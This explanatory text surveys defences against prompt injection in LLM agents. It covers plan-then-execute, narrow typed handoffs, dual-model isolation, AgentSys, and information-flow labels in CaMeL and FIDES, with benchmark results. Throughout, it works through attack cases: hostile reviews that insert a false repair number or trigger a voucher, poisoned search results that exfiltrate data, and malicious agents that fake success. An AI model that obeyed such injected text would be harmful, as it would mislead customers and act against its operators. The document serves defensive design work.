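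In the support pipeline, step 3 would receive the choice from step 1 and the retrieved text, but not the customer's message. If she pasted an email containing an instruction into her message, the instruction could still affect the lookup, but it couldn't directly influence what step 3 writes. The hostile review would be as dangerous as before, because step 3 would still receive it.

This is the opposite of re-grounding, so step 3 could again miss a condition such as a customer's request for no delivery before Friday. Step 1 could pass on a summary, but the summary might include the hostile instruction too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise the same problem for a medical chatbot. Also removing the chatbot's summary of the patient's symptoms gives more protection, but then the chatbot can't tailor its explanation of the diagnosis to what the patient said.

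Removing the message would probably do the shop more harm than good, because the reviews are the main threat and customers mostly want accurate answers. The pattern makes more sense when users have a reason to manipulate the reply and the request fits into a few fixed fields.

### What the support pipeline already prevents

A pipeline that decides, retrieves and then generates already provides part of the protection of plan-then-execute. In the support pipeline, step 1 chooses the lookup before any review arrives, and step 3 has no tools, so a review can't choose an action. The pipeline still doesn't satisfy the full principle, because a review can put false information in the reply.

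Two common changes would remove this protection, as would showing saved replies to step 1 in later runs:

- **Sending retrieved text back to step 1.** The shop might do this so that step 1 can request a second lookup when the first one was not enough. A review could then make step 1 open the customer's order record, and step 3 would read the record and the review together. A safer option is to let step 1 request both lookups at the start, or to have code trigger the second one when the first returns nothing.
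- **Giving step 3 a tool.** If step 3 can issue vouchers, the model chooses whether to issue one immediately after reading the review. The rest of the sequence may still be fixed, but that no longer limits this action.

An engineer thinking only about answer quality might see each of these changes as a small improvement. In the graph, each one adds either an arrow into a step that chooses actions or an action to a step that reads untrusted text.

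### Compiling web tasks into programs

Web tasks are hard for code-then-execute because a program must specify its actions before it reads any pages, and the effect of a click depends on the page. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Baya, a system that works with named operations such as searching for a product.

The researchers first built a catalogue of these operations by hand for each website. Some operations use the site's API, while others run a fixed series of actions in a browser. The catalogue describes each operation's inputs, requirements, effects and possible errors.

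When a user submits a task, a coding agent searches the catalogue and writes a Python program. It also writes tests that use invented responses, because it has no access to the internet or the live website. A separate process then runs the program on the live website. The program may interpret text by calling a model that has no tools, but only 11 of the 627 programs did so during a run.

Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, a benchmark with copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. They tested security with 84 attacks from WASP, a benchmark of instructions hidden in web content. They compared Baya with two agent loops, one of which could use both the browser and Baya's catalogue of operations. The table shows task completion and attack results averaged across three models, one of which was different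 in the attack tests.

| System | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced the agent | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 s |
| Agent loop with browser and catalogue | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 s |
| Agent loop with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 s |

The paper's attack success rates count attacks that influenced the agent's behaviour at some point, whether or not the attacker reached his goal. Counting only attacks that reached the goal, Baya also scored 0%, but so did the agent loops in 11 of their 12 combinations of tools, model and website, and the remaining combination scored 5.6%. The benchmark therefore shows that Baya was unaffected by instructions that often influenced the agent loops, but few of its attacks would have caused the intended harm even against those loops.

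The attacks were also fixed in advance. Chow and colleagues don't try to prevent data-flow attacks, such as a seller tricking the program's model into choosing a counterfeit product. The 0% figure is good evidence that the design keeps injected instructions from choosing operations, but it doesn't show that the results are trustworthy.

The higher completion rate is more surprising, since restrictions usually make a system less useful. Chow and colleagues suggest that named operations and complete programs make tasks easier. Baya may also have benefited from using about twice as many tokens as the agent loop with the catalogue and from being able to revise a failed program up to three times. It did not always complete more tasks, however. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent loop with the catalogue did better on both shop sites, where one click on "Reorder" can replace a long series of operations.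 In the attack tests on the forum with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, while the agent loops completed 91.7% and 100%.

An earlier version of Baya wrote a structured list of operations, with conditions and loops, for a fixed program to carry out. Having Baya write Python instead raised the average completion rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 66.9% to 82.4%. This suggests that the more flexible code-then-execute pattern can be worth its added complexity.

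### How many tasks fit a program

*Position* (Piet, Chow et al., 2026), a paper from the same research group, argues that most web tasks don't need an agent loop. Six annotators considered whether someone could write a suitable program for each of 860 WebArena tasks, given the user's request and a complete description of the site's operations. They judged that 81% of the tasks needed only ordinary code, that the other 19% also needed a model to interpret text, and that none needed a new plan based on what the program found.

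These are judgments about whether a program could exist, not test results. They assume that every site offers a complete and trusted set of operations, which real sites often lack. The forum's own programming interface supported only 33% of its tasks. Someone has to build the missing operations and update them when the site changes.

The 0% figure also depends on the benchmark. WebArena tasks are mostly well defined, whereas people may ask a personal assistant to read their email and deal with whatever is in it. Piet and colleagues agree that a fixed program can't handle such requests. They also prefer agent loops for open-ended exploration, sites that change often, and tasks that involve many sites.

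### When a page does not match the plan

A program can also fail on a task it is suited to. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who types "furnture" instead of "furniture". The program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, whereas an agent loop would probably notice the problem and try again.

If Baya's program stops with an error, the coding agent receives the old program and a restricted error message, then writes a new version. For example, the error might be that a search doesn't accept a filter for product categories. The message must not contain any content from the website, such as a review or a username. If an operation broke this rule by repeating an attacker's text in an error message, the coding agent would receive that text. Chow and colleagues place this case outside their threat model, so the guarantee depends on the catalogue being built carefully.

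An empty search result doesn't count as an error, so a user who types "furnture" may learn only that the program found nothing. The program's author can reduce these failures by including alternative searches, and the coding agent can ask the user about unclear requests before it writes anything.

### Does replanning reopen the hole?

One objection is that a planner may be unable to repair a failed plan without reading text that explains the failure, and an attacker who wrote that text could use it to influence the new plan.

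Del Rosario and colleagues recommend plan-then-execute because it resists injected instructions, but they also recommend a replanning step that reads the results of all earlier steps. Those results can include hostile text, which the planner would then read just before choosing new actions, as in an agent loop.

Their guide also describes a safer alternative of including fallback branches in the original plan, such as a second search tool to use if the first one fails. This works for failures that the planner can predict. But Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, argue that a plan with a fallback for everything is too permissive to offer much protection.

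Kaer, a system for plans that several agents carry out, restricts the information about a failure that reaches the planner. The failing agent has to choose a reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives none of the agent's own text. The planner can then make only certain types of repair, and only to steps that have not finished. Code checks that the new plan uses only capabilities the user has authorised and sends each agent's output only to permitted recipients.

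A malicious agent can still choose a false reason, but the number of messages it can send this way is small. Suppose the list has eight reasons and the system allows up to three failures. Ignoring which step fails, there are only

1 + 8 + 8² + 8³ = 585

possible sequences of failure reports. An engineer could test how the planner responds to every one of them on a sample task, which would be impossible if the agent could write any text it liked.

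Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on their own benchmark of tasks that require replanning, with attacks by malicious agents. The table shows the share of attacks each system blocked. Magentic-One has no special defence, while ControlValve restricts which agents may run and in what order.

| Model | Kaer | ControlValve | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.3% | 69.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.0% | 80.4% | 47.8% |

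Without attacks, Kaer completed 64.3% of tasks with Sol and 65.7% with Terra, compared with 54.3% and 34.3% for ControlValve. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against Kaer used false outputs rather than replanning. A malicious agent could claim that its step had succeeded and pass on a harmful result, so the planner had no failure to repair. Adding a model to check the outputs let Kaer block 96.8% of attacks with both Sol and Terra.

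These results show that a planner can repair many plans without reading free text, but they don't provide a guarantee like that of Dongol's theorem. The theorem requires that an agent never regains a dangerous tool after reading untrusted text, whereas a repaired plan may add any capabilities that the user has authorised. The protection therefore depends on how much the user authorises at the start.

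When a short list of reasons doesn't contain enough information to repair the plan, Piet and colleagues suggest stopping with an error report, or writing a new program based on an error code and clarification from the user. As a last resort, the system could switch to an agent loop with fewer privileges, but only after the user explicitly agrees. For example, the agent might be able to read pages but need approval for every change. Switching gives up the fixed program's guarantee for the rest of the task, but the user makes that choice rather than a web page.

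## Restricting what an exposed step may pass on

Even with a fixed plan, a hostile review can still influence everything step 3 of the support pipeline writes. If a model has to read untrusted text, the designer can limit its output to a label, a number or a reference to a stored value.

### How much a handoff can carry

A handoff that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

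| What the handoff may contain | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of three labels | 3 | 1.6 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
| A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores | 63³⁰ | 179 |
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000²⁰⁰ | about 3,100 |

Most 200-token sequences are gibberish, so free text can carry less usable information than the table suggests. But a 200-token output can still contain any instruction that fits within that length. A step restricted to three labels can't pass on an instruction, because the programmer wrote all three labels and code can reject any other output.

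A step restricted to a small channel can still pass on a wrong answer, and a single bit is enough to trigger a voucher. The channel's capacity limits how many different results the attacker can cause, but not how much harm the worst one does.

The next model is unlikely to decode a message spread over many labels, because it doesn't know the encoding. An outsider who can observe the labels could still reconstruct private data from many runs, just as they could by observing tool choices.

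*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets only four types of data pass from a model that reads untrusted text to one that has tools: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. Jacob and colleagues argue that none of these can express an instruction. But a number of unlimited length can encode any text, so the permitted range matters as well as the type. In their shopping agent, scores run from 0 to 10, and they keep lists short so that an attacker can't encode a longer message.

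A handoff can also be validly formatted and still carry an instruction. JSON, a common format for structured data, allows a field to contain any text. Code can confirm that a field called "name" holds text, but not that the text is a name. A length limit helps somewhat. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent should see unfamiliar code only as a formal description, with method names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to get through, but 30 characters can hold a short command. For a medical chatbot, they propose a symptom form with no open-ended text. This prevents injection through the form, but it works only if the symptoms fit the form.

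### Map-reduce: one model per review

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without tools processes each document, and a later operation combines the restricted results. Suppose a customer asks whether a coffee machine is noisy. The shop could answer in three steps:

1. Code sends each review to its own model call, which must choose between "quiet", "noisy" and "not mentioned".
2. Code discards any output that is not one of these labels.
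3. Code counts the labels and puts the totals into a prepared sentence, such as "6 of the 20 reviewers call this machine noisy".

The hostile review can add one false label, but it can't change how a model reads the other reviews, because each call reads only one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could do as much with an ordinary dishonest review. In their own example, a product recommender sorts reviews into fixed categories such as "good price" and "easy to use". The customer may not think of every relevant category, so the researchers suggest having a model propose some first.

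If a model rather than code combines the results, it must see only restricted outputs. The method of combining them should also tolerate a few false values. Suppose nine honest reviewers each give a machine 8 out of 10 and the attacker gives it 0. The mean falls to 7.2, but the median stays at 8. An attacker who posts ten such reviews can also set the median, so the shop still needs a way to prevent fake accounts.

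Jacob and colleagues use the median in their shopping agent. A quarantined model scores each review on its relevance and on how strongly it supports the product. The agent that can buy things receives the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page, but not the reviews.

### Dual-model: using a value without reading it

Labels can't carry a summary of the reviews. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to deliver one without showing it to the model that controls the tools. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses actions, a quarantined model reads untrusted text, and ordinary code passes values between them. If the customer asks for a summary of the reviews, it works like this:

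1. The privileged model asks for the reviews. Code fetches them, stores them as VAR1 and tells the model only that VAR1 exists.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. Code gives the reviews to the quarantined model and stores its answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name VAR2 and the shop's real repair number. Code replaces VAR2 with the summary and sends the reply.

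The hostile review can't make the privileged model call a tool, because that model never reads the review or the summary. But the summary may still include the attacker's phone number, and the customer would then get two repair numbers. An action can also take a stored value as an argument. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a quarantined model finds an email address in a document and code sends a message to it, so a hostile document could supply the attacker's address. Dongol's formal model similarly shows that the split stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value that the plan uses. Willison later wrote that CaMeL addresses a flaw in his pattern.

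The privileged model also can't base a decision on a value it never reads. Jacob and colleagues present this as the main limit of the pattern, which they say returns no content at all to the privileged model. Willison's post allows one exception, in which the privileged model receives a category that code has checked against a fixed list. The typed handoffs of Jacob and colleagues extend this exception to numbers and combinations of several fields.

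Willison calls his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a single programming mistake shows the privileged model a stored value. He also warns against trusting the quarantined model's output after other models have rewritten it.

A value withheld from the privileged model may still reach it later if code stores the value somewhere the model can access. In Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent, the privileged model receives a list of time slots but not the other person's description of the meeting. Code copies that description into the user's calendar, which the privileged model can access. Unless the software hides such descriptions from the model in later runs, a hostile one could reach it the next time the user schedules a meeting.

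### AgentSys

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies isolation to an agent loop. The main agent chooses each tool call using the results of earlier ones, but it never sees the raw output. With each call, it declares a schema listing the fields to be returned and their types. A separate model call, the worker, then reads the tool's output and fills in the fields without seeing the user's request or the main agent's history.

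Workers can call further tools, each with its own worker, so they are not quarantined models in the strict sense. If a worker tries to call a tool that could change something, a validator model compares the call with the user's request and earlier calls. If the validator rejects the call, a sanitizer model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the tool's output, and the worker starts again. After a fixed number of attempts, the worker returns an error from a preset list.

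The isolation has two gaps. The main agent accepts any valid JSON object, even one without the declared fields and types, although Wen and colleagues describe the returned values as schema-validated. They also acknowledge that a text field can contain an instruction. The validator never receives tool outputs, but it receives the arguments of the proposed call, which a worker wrote after reading untrusted text.

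The main test used GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with a fixed attack. The table also shows the results with parts of the system removed.

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.66% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.78% |
| Without isolation | 62.5% | 50.2% | 8.62% |
| Without validator (sanitizes every output) | 50.9% | 53.2% | 0.18% |
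| Without sanitizer | 57.7% | 52.5% | 1.54% |
| Without validator and sanitizer | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.19% |

Isolation alone lowered the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19%, even though workers could return free text. This is probably because a worker that has to fill in a few fields leaves out most of the text it reads, including the attacker's. The valid format explains little of the drop. Sanitizing every output stopped more attacks but also removed information that the tasks needed.

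With isolation alone, the agent's task completion rate was 7.4 points lower than with no defence, although Wen and colleagues say that isolation also helps the agent complete tasks by keeping its context short. Adding a validator and a sanitizer more than reversed this loss when there was no attack, which is hard to explain. Perhaps the validator also stops workers from taking needless actions, or some of the difference is due to chance.

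On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten scenarios, the attack success rate was 4.25%. The paper calls utility there high, although agents using a simpler defence that marks untrusted text completed slightly more tasks when not under attack.

AgentSys used about four times as many tokens on AgentDojo as the undefended agent. Two stricter systems, IsolateGPT and CaMeL, stopped every attack in the same test but completed only 6.3% and 30.0% of the tasks.

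### Other models and long tasks

The paper's claim that AgentSys slightly improves utility holds for only two of the six models tested on AgentDojo.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, AgentSys | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 64.4% | 30.66% | 0.78% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 76.7% | 51.68% | 2.54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8% | 74.9% | 3.79% | 0.28% |
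| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3% | 84.1% | 7.84% | 1.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% | 72.7% | 36.90% | 4.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 26.4% | 14.11% | 3.45% |

Even the gain for GPT-4o-mini depends on how the researchers averaged the results. They gave equal weight to four groups of tasks, but the percentages are consistent with groups of 16, 21, 20 and 40 tasks. With those group sizes, the undefended agent completed 66 of the 97 tasks and AgentSys completed 64. When every task counts equally, only GPT-4o did better with AgentSys. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, resisted most attacks without AgentSys. Adding it lowered attack success by a further 3.5 points but also lowered utility by about ten points.

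Wen and colleagues argue that an injected instruction does more harm the longer it stays in the context. As evidence, they report the success rates of attacks on the undefended agent, grouped by the round in which the instruction first appeared.

| Length of run in tool calls | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
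| 4 | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

The pattern fits their argument, but other causes could contribute. If the length counts the calls the agent actually made, attacks in the last round would almost always fail, because most attacks need another call. A successful attack would also lengthen the run by adding calls.

The undefended agent's overall utility of 63.54% is the sum of 44.46% from short tasks and 19.08% from tasks with more than three tool calls. The paper reports the difference as a fall in utility on longer tasks, but the two figures are contributions to the total, not success rates for each group. They can still be compared between systems. AgentSys completed about 29% more long tasks than the undefended agent and about 11% fewer short ones. This agrees with Anchan and Sen's model, in which a handoff is more likely to help when it replaces a long context.

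The researchers also attacked the return channel directly, using GPT-4o-mini. Handwritten instructions telling the worker to add an extra field raised the attack success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%, and instructions that another model refined over several attempts raised it to 2.06%. On banking tasks, the refined attacks succeeded 6.94% of the time. These rates are low, but a free-text field doesn't guarantee that they would stay low against a better attack.

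### What a narrow handoff leaves out

A restricted handoff doesn't always make a pipeline less reliable. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs to prevent misunderstandings between agents. In their example, a contractor asks an assistant to arrange a trip to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent as free text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the assistant had passed on the request as a form, the booking agent would have seen that the departure airport was missing and asked for it.

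The form helps because its designer knew that every flight needs a departure airport, but what reviewers will write is harder to predict. If several reviewers write that a machine is noisy only until the customer removes a transport lock, the label "noisy" omits the advice that the customer needs. Missing relationships between facts are also why Bu and colleagues' pipelines lost so much accuracy.

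The shop could add a label for the transport lock once it knows about the problem. It could also add a field for other remarks to cover the next unexpected detail, but the attacker could then use that field to pass on free text again. The dual-model pattern partly solves this, because code can show the customer the original remarks, marked as reviews, without any privileged model reading them. However, the privileged model still can't use the remarks to decide what to do, and the customer may believe a false one.

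### The customer's message and the retrieved text

Re-grounding a step on the customer's message doesn't create the same conflict. Suppose a model writes the shop's reply from the label counts and the customer's full message. Its input includes her request for no delivery before Friday, but no text written by a reviewer. Passing the raw reviews to this step would add them to U(s), the set of untrusted texts that can affect its output, while passing her message adds nothing to that set as long as the shop trusts her and she hasn't pasted in someone else's text.

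Code should pass on the user's original message, not a version rewritten by a step that has also read the reviews, because that version could contain the attacker's words.

Re-grounding could also help the workers in AgentSys, which have to infer from field names what the user wants to know. Adding the user's request to their context would introduce no third-party instructions, but it would put any private details in the request next to hostile text, and a worker could copy those details into a tool call.

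When the customer is the possible attacker, as in the voucher variant, her message needs restricting too. Re-grounding the deciding step would let her argue for a voucher. Instead, a quarantined model could assign her complaint to one of a few types, and code could compare that type with her order record. She could still lie about the type, and honest customers with unusual complaints would fare worse. The step that writes the reply could still read her whole message, because that step doesn't affect the voucher. She might make it write something embarrassing and publish a screenshot, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list as a risk to the company's reputation.

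### Measuring security and reliability together

Jacob and colleagues come closest to measuring both effects of a narrow handoff in one system. They compared undefended and restricted versions of each of three agents, using GPT-4o for the shopping and scheduling agents and GPT-5.2 for the agent that fixes software bugs.

| Task | What the privileged model receives from untrusted text | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, restricted | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted |
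|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Median review scores and number of reviews | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | A list of time slots | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Type of bug and locations in the code | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two tasks were unlikely to show a loss. Success in the shopping test depended on finding a product with the right features and price, and GPT-4o wrote the reviews because the benchmark had none. In the scheduling test, the necessary information was a set of times, which fits a fixed list exactly. But bug reports contain explanations that don't fit into categories and line numbers, and the restricted agent's completion rate on that task was 23.3 percentage points lower.

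The 23.3-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the narrow handoff, because the restricted bug-fixing agent also had a planner that proposed three repairs and a judge that chose among them. If these additions helped, the handoff alone reduced performance by more than 23.3 points. Designing the handoff also took considerable testing on separate examples.

Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation, so the 0% rates cover only injected instructions. A false bug report could still direct the agent to the wrong lines. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker hasn't written anything in the code repository, because the agent reads the lines that the handoff points to.

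AgentSys provides a second comparison, in which isolation alone cut attack success by 28.5 points and task completion by 7.4 points, but handoffs could contain free text. Neither study varied how much a handoff could carry while keeping the rest of the system the same. Bu and colleagues varied what a handoff kept, but did not test any attacks.

The shop could run the missing experiment on its own pipeline, with one step reading the reviews and another writing the reply. It could build versions in which the first step passes on a single label, several labels, a short text field or a full summary. Running the same customer questions through each version, with and without hostile reviews, would show how much each restriction reduces the number of correct replies and how many attacks it stops.

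## Tracking where data came from and checking it before each action

Information-flow control restricts only the values that untrusted or private text could have affected, whereas a narrow handoff restricts what a step may pass on regardless of what it has read. Each value carries a provenance label that records who could have influenced it and who may see it, and results inherit the labels of their inputs. Before an action runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. This check doesn't use a model, so instructions in hostile text can't override it.

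### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. In the simplest version, a value is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. When values combine, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, for example. If z comes from x and y, its label is

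ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔, the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

A more detailed label can list the people who may read a piece of data. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a text that draws on both. A trust label can list the people who may have written the data. When two sources are combined, the new label includes everyone on either list, because any of them could have influenced the result.

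Code can't determine which parts of the context affected a model's output, so the output's label is the join of the labels on everything in the context. One untrusted sentence makes the whole output untrusted, even if that sentence had no effect on the output.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the trusted-action policy, a consequential action may run only if both the decision to take it and its sensitive arguments are trusted. Under the permitted-flow policy, an action may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. The permitted-flow policy limits what a message can reveal, but an injected instruction can still trigger the message.

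### The voucher variant with labels

Suppose that in the voucher variant of the support pipeline, a customer complains about her coffee machine, and step 1 chooses product pages and reviews. The shop trusts her message for now.

| Value | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Trusted | Customer and shop |
| Step 1's choice of lookup | Trusted | Customer and shop |
| Reviews on the website | Untrusted | Anyone |
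| Reviews that step 2 retrieves | Untrusted | Customer and shop |
| Step 3's reply | Untrusted | Customer and shop |
| Step 3's yes or no | Untrusted | Customer and shop |

The retrieved reviews have fewer permitted readers than the reviews on the website because the request for them came from a private message. Knowing which reviews the pipeline fetched could reveal what the user asked.

Code then checks the two remaining actions. Step 4 may send the reply, because the customer is a permitted reader and the policy allows untrusted text in a reply. The policy blocks the voucher, because issuing one is a consequential action that here depends on an untrusted yes. The pipeline can refuse the voucher or ask an employee to approve it.

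If step 1 had chosen the order record instead, step 3's answer would have been trusted and the voucher would have gone out. This assumes that the shop trusts the customer's message, even though she benefits if the answer is yes. If the shop labels her message untrusted too, the policy blocks the voucher whatever step 1 chooses.

The labels don't stop the false repair number, because the policy allows the reply that contains it. The shop could also require replies to use only trusted data, but then the assistant could never tell a customer what the reviews say.

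### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), extends the code-then-execute and dual-model patterns. The software that runs the model's program labels every value with its source and checks a policy before each tool call. If a hostile document supplies an email address, the address keeps the document's label, so a policy can block emails to it. However, CaMeL can be restrictive, as its low completion rate in Wen and colleagues' test showed.

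FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the agent loop. When part of a tool's result would make the planning model's context untrusted, code stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For instance, the planner may see who sent an email but not the body. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, open it, or have a quarantined model process it. Opening the variable makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks any consequential action the planner chooses.

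FIDES labels each argument separately, so it can send a colleague an untrusted summary as long as the recipient and the decision to send are trusted.

FIDES can also record how much information a value can carry. A policy may then let an untrusted yes or no guide a consequential action, because a single bit can't contain an instruction. This exception would be a mistake for the shop, since one false yes is enough for the voucher attack to succeed. Costa and colleagues didn't use the feature in their tests.

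FIDES was tested on AgentDojo in 2025, using GPT-4o and one fixed attack. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful injections in a separate test.

| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES without policy checks | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
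| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks, but they cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate from 84.3% to 41.9%. FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables, recovered some of this loss and averaged 50.0%. Its lead over the ordinary agent with policy checks grew from 8 to 16 points with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Travel was an exception with GPT-4o, because many Travel tasks use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context.

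Some of the failures are unavoidable under these policies. In over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on the content of the data. For example, an agent can't complete a task that requires following the instructions in a file if that file is untrusted.

The zeros depend on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels fitted the attacks in advance. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show that a company could label a real inbox correctly. The researchers also left out attacks that only changed the text of an answer, as the false repair number does.

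### Planning around the policy

FIDES doesn't give its planner the policy, so the planner may open a variable unnecessarily and lose the ability to act. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES. Its tool descriptions include the policy that applies to each tool, and the agent tracks the label of its own context. It is also instructed to explain, before opening a variable, why this is necessary and which tools it will call afterwards.

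PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which relabels it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten jobs that each need a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten. Otherwise, it would have to ask for approval ten times.

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier evaluations made such systems look worse than they are. Those studies found that strict policies reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they compared an undefended agent, which never needs approval, to a defended agent that gets no human help. In practice, many products ask for approval before any consequential action. The researchers therefore count how many approvals each system needs across the whole benchmark.

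| Model | System | Tasks completed, approvals allowed | Tasks completed, no approvals | Number of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 69.8% | 59.1% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7% | 53.2% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 73.2% | 59.4% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
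| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every four completed tasks, and FIDES needed about one for every two. The 2.5-point difference in completion is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. PRUDENTIA's advantage was much larger with GPT-5. But with GPT-4o, it needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. Planning around a policy therefore seems to require a model that reasons well.

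No real users took part. The researchers assumed that a user would approve every necessary action, and they counted approvals only in runs that completed the task. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that the policy didn't allow, and a real user would have had to deal with those requests too.

The count also gives equal weight to an endorsement and an approval, although an endorsement is riskier. If a user endorses the email without noticing a hostile sentence in it, that sentence can influence all ten actions. Approving the actions one by one gives the user a chance to notice the strange one.

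With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA also used 3.3 to 5.9 times as many input tokens as FIDES on banking, travel and office tasks. Most of these tokens were cached, which makes them cheaper.

### Implicit flow

In the voucher variant, code sets the amount and takes the recipient from the customer's session, so both arguments are trusted. A system that checked only the arguments would issue the voucher, even though the reviews influenced whether the action ran. This is an implicit flow, in which untrusted or secret data affects an action by choosing a branch, without appearing in the action's arguments.

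To catch it, the software has to add the label of the condition to every action in the branch. If the condition has label ℓ(c), an action with label ℓ(a) gets

ℓ(a) ⊔ ℓ(c).

Under this rule, if the "yes" is untrusted, the voucher decision is also untrusted. FIDES does something similar for trust by giving each tool call the label of the context in which the model chose it.

Secrecy is harder to protect. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent someone who can see the sequence of tool calls from inferring private data. They consider full protection too restrictive, because an agent that might have read something secret could then do almost nothing that outsiders can see.

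In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim that FIDES also misses implicit flows that affect trust. In their example, a poisoned search result tells an agent to send its findings to an outside server, and the agent calls a different tool than it normally would. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, their system NeuroTaint detected harmful flows with an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. But FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it should block the call in the example, because the agent chose it after reading an untrusted search result. Cai and colleagues describe FIDES as checking known paths between tools, so the version they tested may have lacked the trusted-action policy.

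NeuroTaint examines logs after a run, so it doesn't prevent anything. To detect an implicit flow, it replaces the suspicious text with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. An engineer could use this to find missing labels or policies.

Labels can get lost between runs. In another of their examples, an agent stores a confidential forecast in its memory and days later copies the figures into a report. If the software saved the forecast without its label, no check in the later run can detect that the figures were confidential. For the same reason, if the shop saved replies in the customer's file, it would have to save each reply's label too.

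### What the proofs establish about dual-model designs

Dongol tested several dual-model designs against the definition of security described earlier, which compares an agent with one whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. In each design, the agent follows a fixed plan. It reads the user's private notes and the attacker's email, then prompts a quarantined model for an answer based on both.

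| Labels | What the plan then does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the answer to the attacker | Leaks |
| On data | Tries to send the answer to the attacker | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests |
| On data | Sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer | Leaks |

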